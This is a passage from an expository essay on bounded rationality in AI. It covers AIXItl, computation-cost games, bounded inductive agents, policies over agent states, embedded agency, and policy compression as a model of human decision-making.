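Marcus Hutter's program AIXItl has a guarantee of a similar form, but with an enormous factor. AIXItl is a computable variant of AIXI, an ideal agent that maximises its expected total reward across all computable environments. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI gives more weight to simpler environments, with weight 2^(−ℓ) for an environment described by a program of ℓ bits. No computer can carry out the full calculation, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence.

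In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter considers only programs of at most L bits that take at most T steps to choose each action. His agent, AIXItl, runs all of them, roughly 2^L programs, every time it has to act. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it would earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Since a program with inflated estimates would always have its action chosen, AIXItl admits only programs that are proven never to overestimate. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, before AIXItl starts, it finds these proofs by generating every string of a set length and checking which are valid proofs.

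AIXItl then does at least as well as every program it admits, judged by those guaranteed estimates, but it needs about 2^L × T steps for each action. If L is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, 2^L is about 10^301. The need for proofs also weakens the result. If nobody can prove anything useful about an excellent chess program's estimates, the program can qualify only by giving a very low estimate, such as zero, and AIXItl may ignore its moves.

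AIXItl takes far longer than the T steps it allows its competitors. Hutter would have preferred an agent that stays within T steps and is at least as good as every other program that does, but he thought there might be no such agent. This is consistent with Russell and Subramanian's argument that a best program must exist, because they average over situations, while Hutter requires AIXItl to match its competitors after every history. AIXItl even has to consider programs that would have acted differently up to now, since one of them may be the best from here on. The machine with two buttons shows why this requirement is so demanding, since no program it can run is best for both colours of light. AIXItl would get round this by running the best program for each colour and choosing between them, but the machine has no room to do that.

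### Games in which computation is costly

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) let computation lower a player's utility instead of setting a fixed limit on it. Each player in their games chooses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a program. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine on each input, which can represent running time, memory or the length of the program. A player's utility depends on the actions the machines take and on the machines' complexity.

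They begin with a one-player game. The player sees a random odd number and must either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. A right answer earns $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining earns $1. The player should always work out the answer if computation is free, but declining is better than working it out if the computation costs more than $1. For a number of about 100 bits, guessing "composite" without checking loses about $27 on average, because roughly one such number in 35 is prime. Primes become rarer as numbers get longer, so beyond about 2,900 bits the blind guess is better than declining.

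In this game too, the best program can do worse than another in a particular case. If a 100-bit number is prime, a machine that always outputs "prime" earns $2 without computing anything, while the machine that declines earns $1. The first machine would still be a bad choice for a player who hasn't seen the number. Halpern and Pass therefore judge machines by their average performance over all inputs, as Russell and Subramanian do.

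With several players, there may be no Nash equilibrium, a combination of programs in which each is the best reply to the others. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, and each loses 2 points from their payoff for using a program that randomises, or 1 point for using one that doesn't. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before the deduction and has a smaller deduction, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one of them could do better by switching, so the game has no equilibrium. Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium always exists if randomising carries no extra deduction, the players choose among finitely many deterministic machines and there are finitely many possible inputs. Their proof also assumes that a computer can calculate the game's probabilities and payoffs.

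Counting computation against a player's payoff can also explain behaviour that ordinary game theory cannot. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player gets −5. When the game is repeated for a known number of rounds, standard theory predicts that both players will defect in every round, but people often cooperate.

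Halpern and Pass considered tit for tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The best way to exploit it is to cooperate until the final round and then defect, which requires counting the rounds. If each round's payoff is weighted 0.9 times as much as the previous round's, defecting in the final round of a 50-round game gains only about 0.01. If using the memory needed to count reduces a player's payoff by more than that, neither player gains by abandoning tit for tat.

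If theorists can choose the penalties for computation freely, their theory risks explaining any behavior. Halpern and Pass acknowledged that any computable strategy becomes the best one if the penalty for switching to another is large enough. The explanation of tit for tat therefore needs independent evidence that counting rounds carries a penalty. Halpern and Pass suggested showing players how many rounds remain and seeing whether the players cooperate less.

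### Learning which advice to trust

All these approaches evaluate programs from the outside. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) instead describes how an agent with limited computation should learn from a long series of decisions. At each decision, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The limit on computation applies to these hypotheses, for example by including only those that a program can compute within a given time.

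A boundedly rational inductive agent has to satisfy two conditions. In the long run, the rewards it estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it gets. And if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the hypothesis's predictions by a total that grows without limit.

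Their example uses the binary digits of π. In each round, the agent can take a known amount x or a bet that pays the value of some remote digit, which is 0 or 1. Computing the digit would take too long, and no feasible method predicts it better than chance. One hypothesis always recommends taking x and promises exactly x. That promise is always kept, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 0.5. In tests the bet pays 0.5 on average, so the estimates must also rise to at least 0.5. To earn as much as it estimates, the agent has to take x when x is above 0.5 and bet when it is below. If x is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent will earn 0.625 per round on average. Perfect rationality provides no guidance here except to compute the digit, which the agent can't do in time.

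Oesterheld and colleagues also showed how to build such an agent. For each decision, the agent holds an auction among its hypotheses, and none can bid more than its credit. The agent follows the winner, then subtracts the promised reward from the winner's credit and adds the reward it actually gets. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore run out of credit, but every hypothesis regularly receives a small allowance so that it gets more chances. The agent needs slightly more time than its hypotheses, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes, so it generally cannot run within their time limit. AIXItl also exceeds the time limit of the programs it considers, by a far larger factor.

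If one option in each decision reliably yields at least a certain reward, and the agent can identify that option efficiently, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least that high. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent learns to take only the opaque box. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied ended up taking both boxes, but their predictor knew only the probabilities in their policy. In this theory, the predictor foresees the choice itself, so the opaque box is full whenever an agent takes it alone.

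These guarantees apply only in the long run and only to immediate rewards. The agent does not consider how a choice affects later decisions, so the theory does not yet cover the discounted return that reinforcement learning maximises. The theory is therefore hard to compare directly with bounded optimality, which covers long-term rewards but includes no general method for obtaining them.

### Whether anyone can find the best program

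Finding the best of 2^(2^26) chess programs could easily be harder than finding a good move. Even putting a few procedures in the best order can be difficult. Russell and Subramanian found fast methods for some kinds of random deadline, including uniform ones. But John Binder showed that, in general, an algorithm that can learn about the deadline only by querying its probability at one time after another may need exponentially many queries. This looks like the fault Russell and Subramanian found in perfect rationality, except that the designer now faces the impossible calculation.

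The two standards still differ in an important way, because the machine can run a bounded-optimal program but not a perfectly rational one. The designer may also have a larger computer and more time than the agent, and the resulting program can serve for many decisions. Suppose a day's computation leads to a program that earns 0.30 per letter instead of 0.25. If 0.05 is deducted for each second of that day, the gain makes up for the deduction after 86,400 letters, or ten days at six letters a minute. This reply is much weaker when conditions change faster than the designer can respond, or when the agent has to redesign itself while it works.

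A designer can also use the standard without finding the best program, by comparing two programs to see which scores higher. Russell and Subramanian proved a bound for mail-sorting programs assembled from learned procedures. If each procedure's quality is within 0.02 of that of the best procedure with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is at most 0.04 worse than the best one. Here, too, the learning takes place outside the agent, and the resources it uses don't count.

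Halpern and Pass similarly leave out the computation needed to find the best machine. They assume that players already know which machine is best, and they count only the computation needed to run it. They suggest a model in which a player starts with a few machines it understands, one of which generates others. The player would then have to judge whether more thinking was worthwhile, which could restart the regress unless a fixed rule ended it.

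It would also have to judge how likely a machine is to finish in time, or to give the right answer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that such judgements cannot be expected to obey the laws of probability. For example, two logically equivalent statements should have the same probability, but a bounded agent may not have had time to discover the equivalence. This is a serious problem for a theory in which the agent must maximise expected utility. It matters less for bounded optimality, where the expectation is the designer's and the program need not use probabilities at all.

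### A standard for designers

An agent that has to bet on a digit of π is already running some program, and knowing that a better one exists doesn't help it. Oesterheld and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that bounded optimality moves the decision from the agent to its designer. They add that the designer may face the same paradoxes, for example when other agents predict the design and respond to it.

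Russell and Subramanian would accept the description. They chose to evaluate programs because designers control programs rather than individual actions. If it is worth the machine's time to have the agent reflect on its choices, the best program will include that reflection. But the standard scores whole programs, so it does not settle whether a particular action was a mistake, which people often want to know. In the example with the light, the best program presses left on green, which is clearly the wrong action.

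*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests judging decisions themselves, by whether they were reasonable given the information, time and resources available. This is closer to how people judge each other, but it needs an account of what is reasonable. A decision could count as reasonable if a bounded-optimal program might have made it, and pressing left on green would then be reasonable. I think that is right for the tiny machine, which had no room for anything better, but too lenient for a machine that did.

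### The assumed distribution of environments

The best program also depends on the probabilities that the designer assigns to different environments. A designer who expects the mail sorter's deadline to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds might reasonably have it run all three procedures in order. If the deadline is always 6 seconds, that program earns 0.2, while the medium procedure alone would have earned 0.5. The program is still bounded-optimal for the distribution that the designer assumed.

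Sometimes the designer can measure the distribution, as with the arrival times of letters. Where this isn't possible, the worst-case version of asymptotic bounded optimality doesn't require probabilities, but it ignores how rare the worst case is. The program built from doubling deadlines works even when the deadline is unknown, but it may need a machine four times faster.

AIXI's weights apply to every computable environment, so its designer doesn't have to choose which ones to include. But the weights depend on the programming language used to describe the environments, since an environment with a long description in one language may have a short one in another. Boundedly rational inductive agents need no distribution over environments. However, the theorems about them don't specify how many decisions it takes to reach good performance, so the owner of a machine that will sort a million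 letters can't use them to determine whether a million is enough.

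## The view that a policy should cover the agent's memory, not the world

Bounded optimality restricts which agent functions are allowed, while another proposal changes the function's input. A machine usually can't see the state of the world, and it can't keep its whole history, so it acts on whatever its memory holds at that moment. Some researchers therefore define a policy as a function from agent states to actions, where the agent state is everything inside the agent: its memory, its parameters and any unfinished computations.

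### The four parts of a bounded agent

Abel and colleagues describe a bounded agent by a finite set of agent states, a starting state, an update rule u and a policy π. After each observation, the update rule gives the next agent state:

sₜ = u(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here sₜ₋₁ is the previous agent state, aₜ₋₁ the last action and oₜ the new observation. The policy then gives a probability for each action in state sₜ.

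Such an agent still has an agent function over histories, because the history determines the agent state. But there are many functions over histories that no bounded agent can implement. Suppose an agent gets the same observation at every step and should press a button only at prime-numbered steps. With finitely many states, it must eventually return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. The primes never start following a repeating pattern, so the agent must eventually make a mistake.

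This definition needs no separate component for learning. If the agent is a neural network, its weights are part of the agent state, and the update rule includes the procedure that adjusts them. The policy is the fixed operation of running the network with whatever weights are in memory. Learning therefore changes only the agent state, whereas most researchers would say that it changes the network's policy. Abel and colleagues claim that the definition covers every implemented agent whose updates do not use random bits.

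The update rule takes the last action as an input. This determines what the agent does after someone overrides one of its moves, which a program's code can leave unspecified.

### One bit in a corridor

Suppose an agent enters a corridor where a lamp by the door lights up on the left or the right with equal probability. The lamp shows which way to turn at the junction at the far end, but the agent can see it only from the door. Every cell between the door and the junction looks the same. The correct turn earns a reward of 1 and the wrong turn 0, and then the agent starts again at the door.

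An agent that remembers nothing needs two states, "walking" and "turning". If it turns left with probability p, it succeeds with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Picking at random would eventually get an agent past a shut door, but it doesn't help here.

One bit of memory doubles the number of states to four:

| Agent state | Action | Next agent state |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, left | Forward | "Turning, left" at the junction, otherwise the same |
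| Walking, right | Forward | "Turning, right" at the junction, otherwise the same |
| Turning, left | Turn left | "Walking", with the side of the new lamp |
| Turning, right | Turn right | "Walking", with the side of the new lamp |

This agent always succeeds with four entries, whether the corridor has ten cells or ten thousand. A policy over histories would need far more, because three actions and four observations (left lamp, right lamp, plain corridor and junction) give about 10^108 histories of 100 steps.

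In this example, no change to the policy can help the agent with two states, because its update rule has already discarded the information about which side the lamp was on. The designer's main decision is therefore what the agent should remember.

### When a bounded agent has converged

In a Markov decision process, an agent has converged when its behaviour in each state stops changing. That definition can't be applied to an agent described without reference to the world's states, so Abel and colleagues offer two others.

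One definition of convergence concerns behaviour and uses the agent's minimal size, which is the smallest number of agent states that could reproduce everything the agent might do in its environment from a given time on. The agent has converged when this number can't fall any further. Suppose an agent tries each of two slot machines 50 times and then always plays the one that paid more often. While it is testing, it needs many states to keep count. Afterwards a single state is enough, so its minimal size falls to 1. The corridor agent with one bit has a minimal size of 4 throughout, because it has to remember a new lamp on every run.

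The other account concerns performance. It defines an agent's distortion as the largest difference between its expected performance on two occasions when it is in the same agent state. If the distortion is zero, expected performance changes only when the agent state does. For example, if performance is measured by the expected reward from the next turn and the two-state agent always turns left, its expected reward while walking is 1 if the lamp was on the left and 0 if it was on the right. Its distortion is therefore 1. The four-state agent's expected reward is always 1, so its distortion is 0.

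Abel and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process, any bounded agent that keeps its latest observation in memory has zero distortion from the first step, which is an odd consequence of performance convergence. The agent may have learned nothing yet, but anything it learns will change its agent state, so its performance is the same whenever it returns to a given agent state. Zero distortion therefore shows that the agent's memory is enough to predict its performance, not that the agent has finished learning.

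### Learning with an incomplete memory

In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Shi Dong, Benjamin Van Roy and Zhengyuan Zhou ask how well an agent can learn when its memory omits relevant information. They assume little about the environment. The next observation may depend on the whole history, the environment need not reset, and the agent doesn't know how long it will run.

They divide the agent state into a summary of the current situation, the agent's knowledge, and a remainder that holds a clock. The designer fixes in advance how the summary changes after each observation. The agent learns a table of estimated values for each action under each summary. It adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried so that it tries them more often. It also plans further ahead as it gathers data.

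The example is a service station where each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always finishes in one step. Slow service is free but has only a 50% chance of finishing at each step. Fewer customers arrive if any of the last dozen had a long wait. The agent's summary records only whether a customer is present, so it omits the station's reputation.

Always serving fast earns the highest possible average, $0.50 per step. In simulations, the learning agent eventually earned more as its estimates came to reflect how service affects later arrivals. Two simpler agents never stopped serving slowly. One assumed that the arrival rate was fixed. The other tried fast service on occasional customers, which helps little when one long wait among the last twelve is enough to keep people away.

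Dong, Van Roy and Zhou define distortion, Δ, as the largest difference in an action's best achievable value between two histories that lead to the same summary. They prove that, under a mild condition, the agent's long-run average reward is at most 4Δ below the best that any policy could earn. In some environments, even the best policy based on the summary falls short by Δ, so their bound is within a factor of four of the best possible bound.

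If Δ is zero, the agent's total shortfall after T steps, which they call its regret, is at most roughly

(√(SA) + τ) × T^(4/5) + SA × T^(1/5) + τ⁵

This bound omits constant and logarithmic factors. S is the number of summaries, A is the number of actions, and τ measures how long the best policy based on the summary takes to reach its long-run average reward. The number of states in the world does not appear. But learning may be slow, because the bound on the average shortfall per step eventually falls only as T^(−1/5). Reducing that bound to a tenth of its value then takes 100,000 times as many steps.

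The guarantee is much weaker when the summary is poor. In the corridor, an agent that remembers nothing has a distortion of at least 1, because turning left is worth 1 more after a left lamp than after a right one. The theorem then allows a shortfall of 4 per step, although no reward is above 1. So the guarantee is of little use to a designer unless the summary already includes nearly everything that matters. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou acknowledge that fixing the summary in advance is a limitation, and mention MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own update rule.

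Their agent is also not quite bounded in Abel and colleagues' sense, because its clock and its counts of past actions grow without limit. This hardly matters in practice, since 40 bits are enough to count a trillion steps.

### Worlds too big to finish learning

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton doubt that agents can usually store nearly everything that matters. Their big world hypothesis, published in 2024, is that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. According to a notice by the research institute Amii (2023) for an earlier talk by Javed, the agent therefore cannot represent the optimal policy.

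Javed and Sutton argue that more powerful computers will not solve this problem, partly because more computation also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to represent. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts their hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and co-authors, according to which models trained on enough varied data converge towards a shared representation of reality. If that is right, an agent trained in a sufficiently rich simulation might need no further learning in the real world. Neither hypothesis has been proved, and each could be true of some problems.

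Suppose the lamp in the corridor breaks, and the correct side instead follows a long, irregular schedule that changes about once every 100 runs and favours neither side overall. An agent large enough to store the schedule could be right every time, with nothing left to learn. An agent with one bit is too small to store the schedule, but it can store which side was correct last time. It would then make one mistake at each change and be right in about 99 runs out of 100. If it stopped updating that bit, its success rate would fall to about 50 per cent.

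In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) call a problem continual if its best agents never stop learning. To make this precise, they choose a set of behaviours, called a basis, and treat an agent as switching between these behaviours in response to its history. The agent stops learning if, after some history that can occur, it behaves like one member of the basis forever.

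If the basis contains only "always turn left" and "always turn right", the agent with one bit keeps switching between them, so it never stops learning. But if the basis also includes "turn to the side that gave a reward last time", the same agent matches a member of the basis from the start and never learns. Whether an agent counts as a continual learner therefore depends on the basis. Abel and colleagues say this explicitly, and they prove that every agent has infinitely many bases that do not contain it but whose members it can be seen as switching between.

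The agent's minimal size also stays at 4 throughout, so by the earlier definition its behaviour has converged. This is consistent with the fact that its stored bit keeps changing, because the rules for updating and using that bit stay the same. Continual learning is a good reason not to expect a final mapping from the world's states to actions, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks a complete policy over its own states.

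In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) want the field to stop treating learning as a search for a final solution. They also object to its focus on environments. The field has a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but none of an agent. The four-part definition is a natural candidate. Finally, they would keep the idea that maximising reward can express every goal, but draw attention to its restrictions, such as the requirement that an agent be able to rank any two outcomes.

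They leave open how to evaluate agents when no optimal solution is available. The broken lamp suggests that evaluation is not always difficult, since 99 per cent is better than 50. Judging whether 99 per cent is good enough is harder, because it requires some idea of what other agents of the same size could achieve.

### Building the agent out of the world

A designer can make the world bigger than the agent by limiting the agent's memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object that such limits are arbitrary and hide the benefits of building larger agents. They instead make the agent part of its environment, which must then be larger than the agent.

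Lewandowski and colleagues use Conway's Game of Life as their example of a suitable environment. It is an endless grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet the grid can simulate any computer. An agent is a finite region of the grid with cells for input, output and internal state. They prove that the agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable world if, over the time it takes for one update, nothing outside its internal cells can affect them except through the input cells. Because the agent has finitely many internal cells, it can't produce some patterns of behaviour.

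This doesn't establish the big world hypothesis. The corridor agent with four states would also be much smaller than any universe containing it, yet it has an optimal policy for its task. Being inside a larger world limits an agent's reward only if the task depends on more of that world than the agent can represent.

Lewandowski and colleagues propose a different objective, called interactivity, to create a problem in which every agent has to keep learning. Interactivity is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behaviour. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero because its future behaviour is simple, and so does an agent that tosses coins, because its past behaviour doesn't help shorten the program. An agent that repeats one random sequence of 1,000 bits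 scores about 1,000. It has to store those bits, which illustrates their theorem that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity.

But the agent with the repeated sequence could keep its score forever without learning anything new. The theorem that an agent does worse if it stops learning uses an approximate version of interactivity, which measures how much lower a predictor's error is when it keeps learning than when it is frozen. A predictor that stops learning therefore scores zero by definition. This makes the theorem a useful test of continual learning, but not evidence that agents pursuing ordinary rewards also do worse when they stop learning.

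In the experiments, agents observed only their own actions and tried to keep this score high. Deep networks with linear units succeeded, and adding layers raised their scores considerably. Networks with standard nonlinear units failed to keep the score high, and their actions had no predictable pattern.

### Whether the world is a function of the agent's choices

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) make a stronger claim about agents inside their worlds by comparing two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to images on a screen, and he can look for the input that gives the best output. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her choice is a fact about that world, so she has no such function to feed different choices into. She is also too small to hold an accurate, detailed model of the world, so none of the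 hypotheses she considers is exactly right.

Suppose Emmy can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants only money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $5, the probability that she takes the $10 is zero. Her expected gain, given that she takes the $10, is then zero divided by zero, so she can't use it to compare the notes.

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a program that reliably takes the wrong note. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

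Suppose there is a proof that if a program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. With enough time, the program will find the proof and take the $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10 and logic treats an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the program can prove this. According to Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. The program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

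Defining policies over agent states does not prevent this, because Abel and colleagues still treat the environment as a function of the history and the agent's action. A defender can reply that the function is part of the designer's description, and the agent never has to reason with it. A simple learner that tries both notes will record that one is worth 5 and the other 10, without proving anything about itself. The theorem about the Game of Life also shows that an agent can be part of its world and still have well-defined inputs and outputs.

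I find this reply convincing for simple learners, but the theorem doesn't apply if someone can alter the agent's memory directly. And when other parts of the world contain copies of the agent or predict its policy, as in Newcomb's problem, the outcome depends on more than the action it takes. Demski and Garrabrant are right about agents that reason about themselves or meet their own copies, but their examples don't show that every agent inside its world has this problem.

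### Memory kept outside the agent

The boundary can also be unclear when an agent stores information in the world. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as memory does for Inga.

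An agent in the corridor could do something similar if the corridor had a left lane and a right lane and the agent could always see which one it was in. It would move into the lane on the same side as the lamp, walk to the end, and turn towards the side its lane was on. Its actions would depend only on its latest observation, but it would always succeed because its position would store which side the lamp was on.

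Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that reward maximisation does not adequately explain such behaviour. They accept that the behaviour may lead to more reward, but argue that an agent learning from rewards will find it hard to discover, because the Bellman equation treats the effects of missing information as noise. They propose an additional principle, coherence, which is a drive towards a good fit between the agent and its surroundings.

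The lanes example shows how serious the difficulty is. Suppose the agent begins by always walking on the left and always turning left, which succeeds half the time. Its success rate stays the same if it learns only to choose its lane by the lamp, or only to turn towards its own side. Making both changes together raises its success to 100 per cent, but an agent that tries them one at a time sees no improvement from either.

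Storing the bit internally is just as hard to learn, because remembering the lamp earns no reward until the policy uses the memory. This difficulty is a good argument that rewards can be a poor guide for a learner, but a weaker one against reward as a standard, because a designer who wanted the most reward would still choose both changes.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also reject the common explanation that agents use the world to save computation. They object that the agent would have to know what resources each computation needs, and that weighing these needs is another hard optimisation problem. For their own alternative, they suggest expressing coherence mathematically by replacing real numbers with complex ones, but they only sketch how this would work and leave the full theory for later. It is too early to tell whether a drive for coherence would help an agent discover the use of the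 lanes.

### A complete policy over agent states

A policy over agent states is still complete, because it has an entry for every agent state, including those the agent will never enter. One megabyte of memory is 8,388,608 bits, which allows 2^8,388,608 agent states, a number with more than 2.5 million digits. A machine that changed state a billion times a second for a century would enter at most about 3 × 10^18 of them. The grid with ten doors has only 102,400 states, so for an agent with a megabyte of memory, the policy over agent states is far larger than the policy over grid states that it replaces.

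The agent can't store this policy as a table either. With n bits of memory it has 2^n agent states, so a table with even one bit per state would take 2^n bits, which is always more than n.

The best reply is the same as for policies over histories. Nothing has to store the table, because the machine's circuits turn the contents of memory into an action. With a policy over memory, an experimenter can even test the entry for an agent state that was never reached, by loading that state into memory and running the machine.

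This argument defends completeness only as a claim about behaviour, and the usual standard of optimality doesn't carry over. In a Markov decision process, some policy is best in every state. There may be no such policy over agent states, because the right action in one agent state can depend on what the policy does in others. An agent at the junction in the left lane should turn left if its policy is to move to the lamp's side, but right if its policy is always to move to the opposite side. A designer therefore has to score the whole agent from its starting point, as bounded optimality does.

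The definition is also incomplete as an account of limited computation, because it limits the agent's memory but not the time it can spend on each step. About 300 bits are enough to record a chess position if we ignore the rules about repeated positions. The policy can be any function of the agent state, so it could give a perfect move for each position. By this definition, a perfect chess player is a bounded agent with a tiny memory, even though no known program could find its moves in a practical amount of time.

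Making the steps shorter can fix this. If each update is a single machine instruction, a long calculation takes many steps, and the world keeps changing while the agent does nothing. Abel and colleagues' definition allows such short steps but doesn't require them. They also define the reinforcement learning problem as finding the best agent in a chosen set, so a designer can restrict the set to agents that a given machine can run on time. The best agent in that set is then bounded-optimal. In the Game of Life, time is limited from the start, because no signal can cross more than one cell per step and the world keeps running while an agent calculates.

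Even then, a designer may not know how much computation to give each decision. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) considers agents that control how often they make decisions. An agent that runs for years may encounter unfamiliar parts of the world or gain access to cheaper computing, so a rate that suited it at first could later be wasteful or too slow. Choosing the rate also takes computation, and the agent benefits only if this is much less than an ordinary decision needs.

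## The view that deliberation should be charged for

A mail sorter that loses 0.05 for every second it takes is penalised for its computing time, but someone has to know how long each procedure runs. A more abstract proposal starts from a default policy, which is what the agent would do without deliberating. The agent then maximises expected utility minus a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from the default.

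### The price of leaving a default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give a general version of this idea. Let q(a) be the probability of action a under the default, and p(a) its probability after deliberation. The agent chooses p to maximise

Σ p(a)U(a) − (1/β) × Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a))

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q, which is zero when the two are the same and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the penalty on deliberation, which is small when β is large.

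At the best p, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. Moving it from b to a gains U(a) − U(b) for each unit of probability moved, and raises the charge by

(1/β) × [log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b))]

The gain and the extra charge must be equal for every pair of actions, which happens only if p(a)/q(a) is proportional to exp(βU(a)). The best policy is therefore

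p(a) = q(a) × exp(βU(a)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0, and the default picks each half the time. Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| β | Probability of the better action | Divergence in nats | Charge | Expected utility minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
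| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.79 |

Always taking the better action has a divergence of 0.69 nats. When β is 1, subtracting this divergence leaves a net value of 0.31, which is less than the agent would get by choosing with a coin toss.

The logarithm comes from two requirements on the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost must be higher for a less probable result, and the total must not depend on the number of stages. For example, the total cost of narrowing eight equally likely options to one must be the same in one step as in three successive halvings. Ortega and Braun prove that only a multiple of the logarithm of the probability satisfies both requirements. They also compare deliberation to pushing a gas molecule into a fraction of its box, which takes work proportional to the same logarithm.

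For a sequence of decisions, they work backwards from the end, as one does with the Bellman optimality equation. If the outcome of each action is certain and rewards are not discounted, the value of a state is

V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ q(a) exp(β × (reward for a + value of the next state))

As β grows, this value approaches that of the best action, so the Bellman equation is a special case. For smaller β, the value accounts for the agent's own future mistakes and the charge for the deliberation needed to avoid them. Suppose an agent can either take a guaranteed reward of 0.7 or go to a state where it will face the two actions above. The Bellman equation values that state at 1, so the agent should go there. With β at 1, the state is worth only 0.62, so the agent should take the 0.7.

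### An action for every state

In the grid with ten doors, the default could be to pick one of the four moves at random. This one-line rule covers all 102,400 states. An agent that deliberates in a few dozen of them and follows the default elsewhere has a complete policy in the behavioural sense, although it has stored very little and weighed almost none of its actions. Ginsberg wanted a planner to take over when a cache of responses had no entry, but following a default takes much less computation than planning.

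The default also determines what the agent would do in states it never reaches. The trade-off does not determine this because, as with bounded optimality, those states do not affect the agent's average score.

The action an agent has ready may not be a good one. If the default in the two-action example gives the better action a probability of only 0.1, an agent with β at 1 picks it with probability 0.23, and an agent with β at 3 picks it with probability 0.69. If the default gives the better action zero probability, the agent never picks it, because doing so would make the divergence infinite. A default can therefore rule out actions permanently, much as an agent cannot plan for a possibility it hasn't conceived.

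One remedy is to learn the default. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning algorithms that do this, using the agent's overall distribution of actions as the default and penalising departures from it in particular states. Policy compression, a theory of human behaviour, is based on the same default.

### Policy compression

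In policy compression, the default P(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all states. The average divergence from it is then the mutual information between states and actions:

I(S; A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a | s) log(π(a | s)/P(a))

Here P(s) is how often state s occurs and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in that state. The quantity, called policy complexity, measures how much an observer could learn about the state from the agent's action. If four equally likely states each require a different action, a perfect policy has a complexity of 2 bits, while one that ignores the state has a complexity of zero.

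In the corridor where a lamp shows which way to turn, an agent that always turns to the lamp's side has a complexity of 1 bit at the junction and earns a reward of 1 each time. If it turns to that side nine times out of ten, its complexity falls to 0.53 bits and it earns 0.9 on average, so giving up a tenth of the reward reduces the complexity by nearly half.

The best compressed policy has the same form as before, with P(a) as the default:

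π(a | s) is proportional to P(a) × exp(βQ(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward for action a in state s. This formula is circular, because P(a) depends on the policy. One can solve it with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which guesses P, calculates the policy, recalculates P from that policy, and repeats until neither changes.

The formula predicts that an agent will tend to favour actions that are common overall, even in states where they are no better than the alternatives. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not predict this.

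### Three images and three keys

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) tested this prediction on 200 people recruited online. Participants did three tasks, each with a control block and a test block. In each block, they saw three images, one at a time, and learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each.

In the first task, one image appeared in 90 of the 150 test trials and the other two in 30 each, whereas all three were equally common in the control block. Each image had one best key and two equally bad ones. When participants made a mistake on a rare image in the test block, they tended to press the key that was right for the common image. The effect was small, with an average difference, divided by its standard deviation across people, of 0.25 for one rare image and 0.15 for the other. Participants showed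 no such preference in the control block.

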